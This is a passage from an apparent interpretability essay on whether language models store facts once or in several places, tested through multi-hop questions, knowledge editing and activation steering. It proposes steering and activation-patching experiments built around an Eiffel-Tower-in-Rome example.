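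Several results suggest that models sometimes use memorised or guessed answers. When Shi changed the subject of two-hop questions so that the bridge entity was different, the unedited Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original answer 7.9% of the time. In another of Shi's tests, cutting all later attention to the bridge position removed only 40% to 48% of correct answers, even when the cut began in the early layers. The remaining correct answers may have come from associations between the subject and the answer, or from information about the bridge entity at other tokens.

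However, a model that can guess an answer doesn't always rely on the guess. Yao and colleagues selected questions that Llama 3 8B could answer without being told how the subject and bridge entity were related. When they edited the first fact, the multi-hop answer changed to match in about 65% of cases, so the model must have been using the bridge entity in those cases. The other 35% might be memorised answers, but AlphaEdit, the editing method they used, often fails on first-hop questions for other reasons.

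The evidence for separate routes comes mainly from the language swap in Claude, and the smaller open models in *JLence* didn't show the same split.

### Patterns that fit more than one account

The restaurant question is a poor way to distinguish copies from memorised answers, since both predict "Paris". The river question is better. If its answer changes to "the Tiber" while the restaurant answer stays "Paris", the model is probably not relying on memorised answers in general, though it may still have memorised the restaurant's city. Less famous businesses inside the tower would make better test cases, provided the model knows they are there.

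If the model still names the Seine, it may have memorised the river, or the steering may come too late. A puzzle like those of Yao and colleagues could help distinguish these explanations. For example, a prompt could state that a guidebook covers Italy on page 6 and France on page 72, then ask which page covers the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The model can't have memorised that answer. If it answers page 6 but still names the Seine, it can reason from the steered location and probably has a separate memory of the river. If it answers page 72, memorisation of the river can't be the whole explanation, although the model may still have a separate record of the tower's country.

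These possibilities can also be true together. A model might store copies of the tower's city at several depths, have a memorised answer for the river, and have no reverse record. The mix may also vary between facts. A model is more likely to have memorised the river near the Eiffel Tower than the river near an obscure building, because people often mention the Eiffel Tower and the Seine together.

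### Whether a failure is about storage

All of these predictions assume that steering gave the model a usable representation of Rome in the right place, which may often be false. The steered activation may be unnatural, as with the oversized function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested, or it may arrive after the layers that look up rivers.

Letting the model write out its reasoning doesn't solve this problem. Once it has written "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", the word "Rome" is in the text, and every layer can use it to find the river. A correct answer then shows little more than that steering can make the model say "Rome", which the direct question already showed. It doesn't show that the steered activation itself could lead to the Tiber.

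In a better experiment, researchers would train a second copy of the model, perhaps with Shi's method or varied documents, until it places the tower in Rome and answers the river question with "the Tiber". They would then run both copies on the same question and insert activations from the trained copy into the original. Laubrock's work on negation shows that copying activations between versions of a model can be informative.

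The comparison would have three parts:

1. Steer the original model at the tower's name with a vector that flips the direct answer, and confirm that the river is still the Seine.
2. Remove the vector and insert the trained copy's activations at the same tokens and the same layer.
3. Repeat the second step at other tokens and layers, including one version that replaces the activations at every token in a layer.

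| Inserted at the steered place | Inserted at other places | Most likely reason that steering failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiber | Not needed | The steering vector was unnatural |
| Seine | Tiber, at other tokens or an earlier layer | The steering was in the wrong place |
| Seine | Seine, until a late layer | Later weights in the original model still favour the old answer |

The last row would be real evidence about storage. When researchers replace the activations at every token in a layer, both models have the same activations there. If the trained copy then answers "the Tiber" and the original answers "the Seine", the difference must come from the weights in the later layers. Those layers may hold a second copy of the tower's location or a memorised answer about the river, and the guidebook question could help show which. Moving the replacement up one layer at a time would show where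 the old record takes effect.

As controls, researchers would need to check that activations from a copy trained to place the tower in Tokyo change the answer to a Tokyo river, and that activations from an untrained copy leave it as the Seine. They should also choose the layers using other landmarks.

Successful propagation also does not show that a model stores a fact in only one place. Nanda and colleagues added their Othello vectors at many layers, and MEGA steers 17 or more. If the model uses several places, vectors added at many layers could override all of them at once, and every consequence would follow just as it would from a single record. Steering at one early layer is a stricter test of whether the model's other answers depend on the representation that researchers changed.
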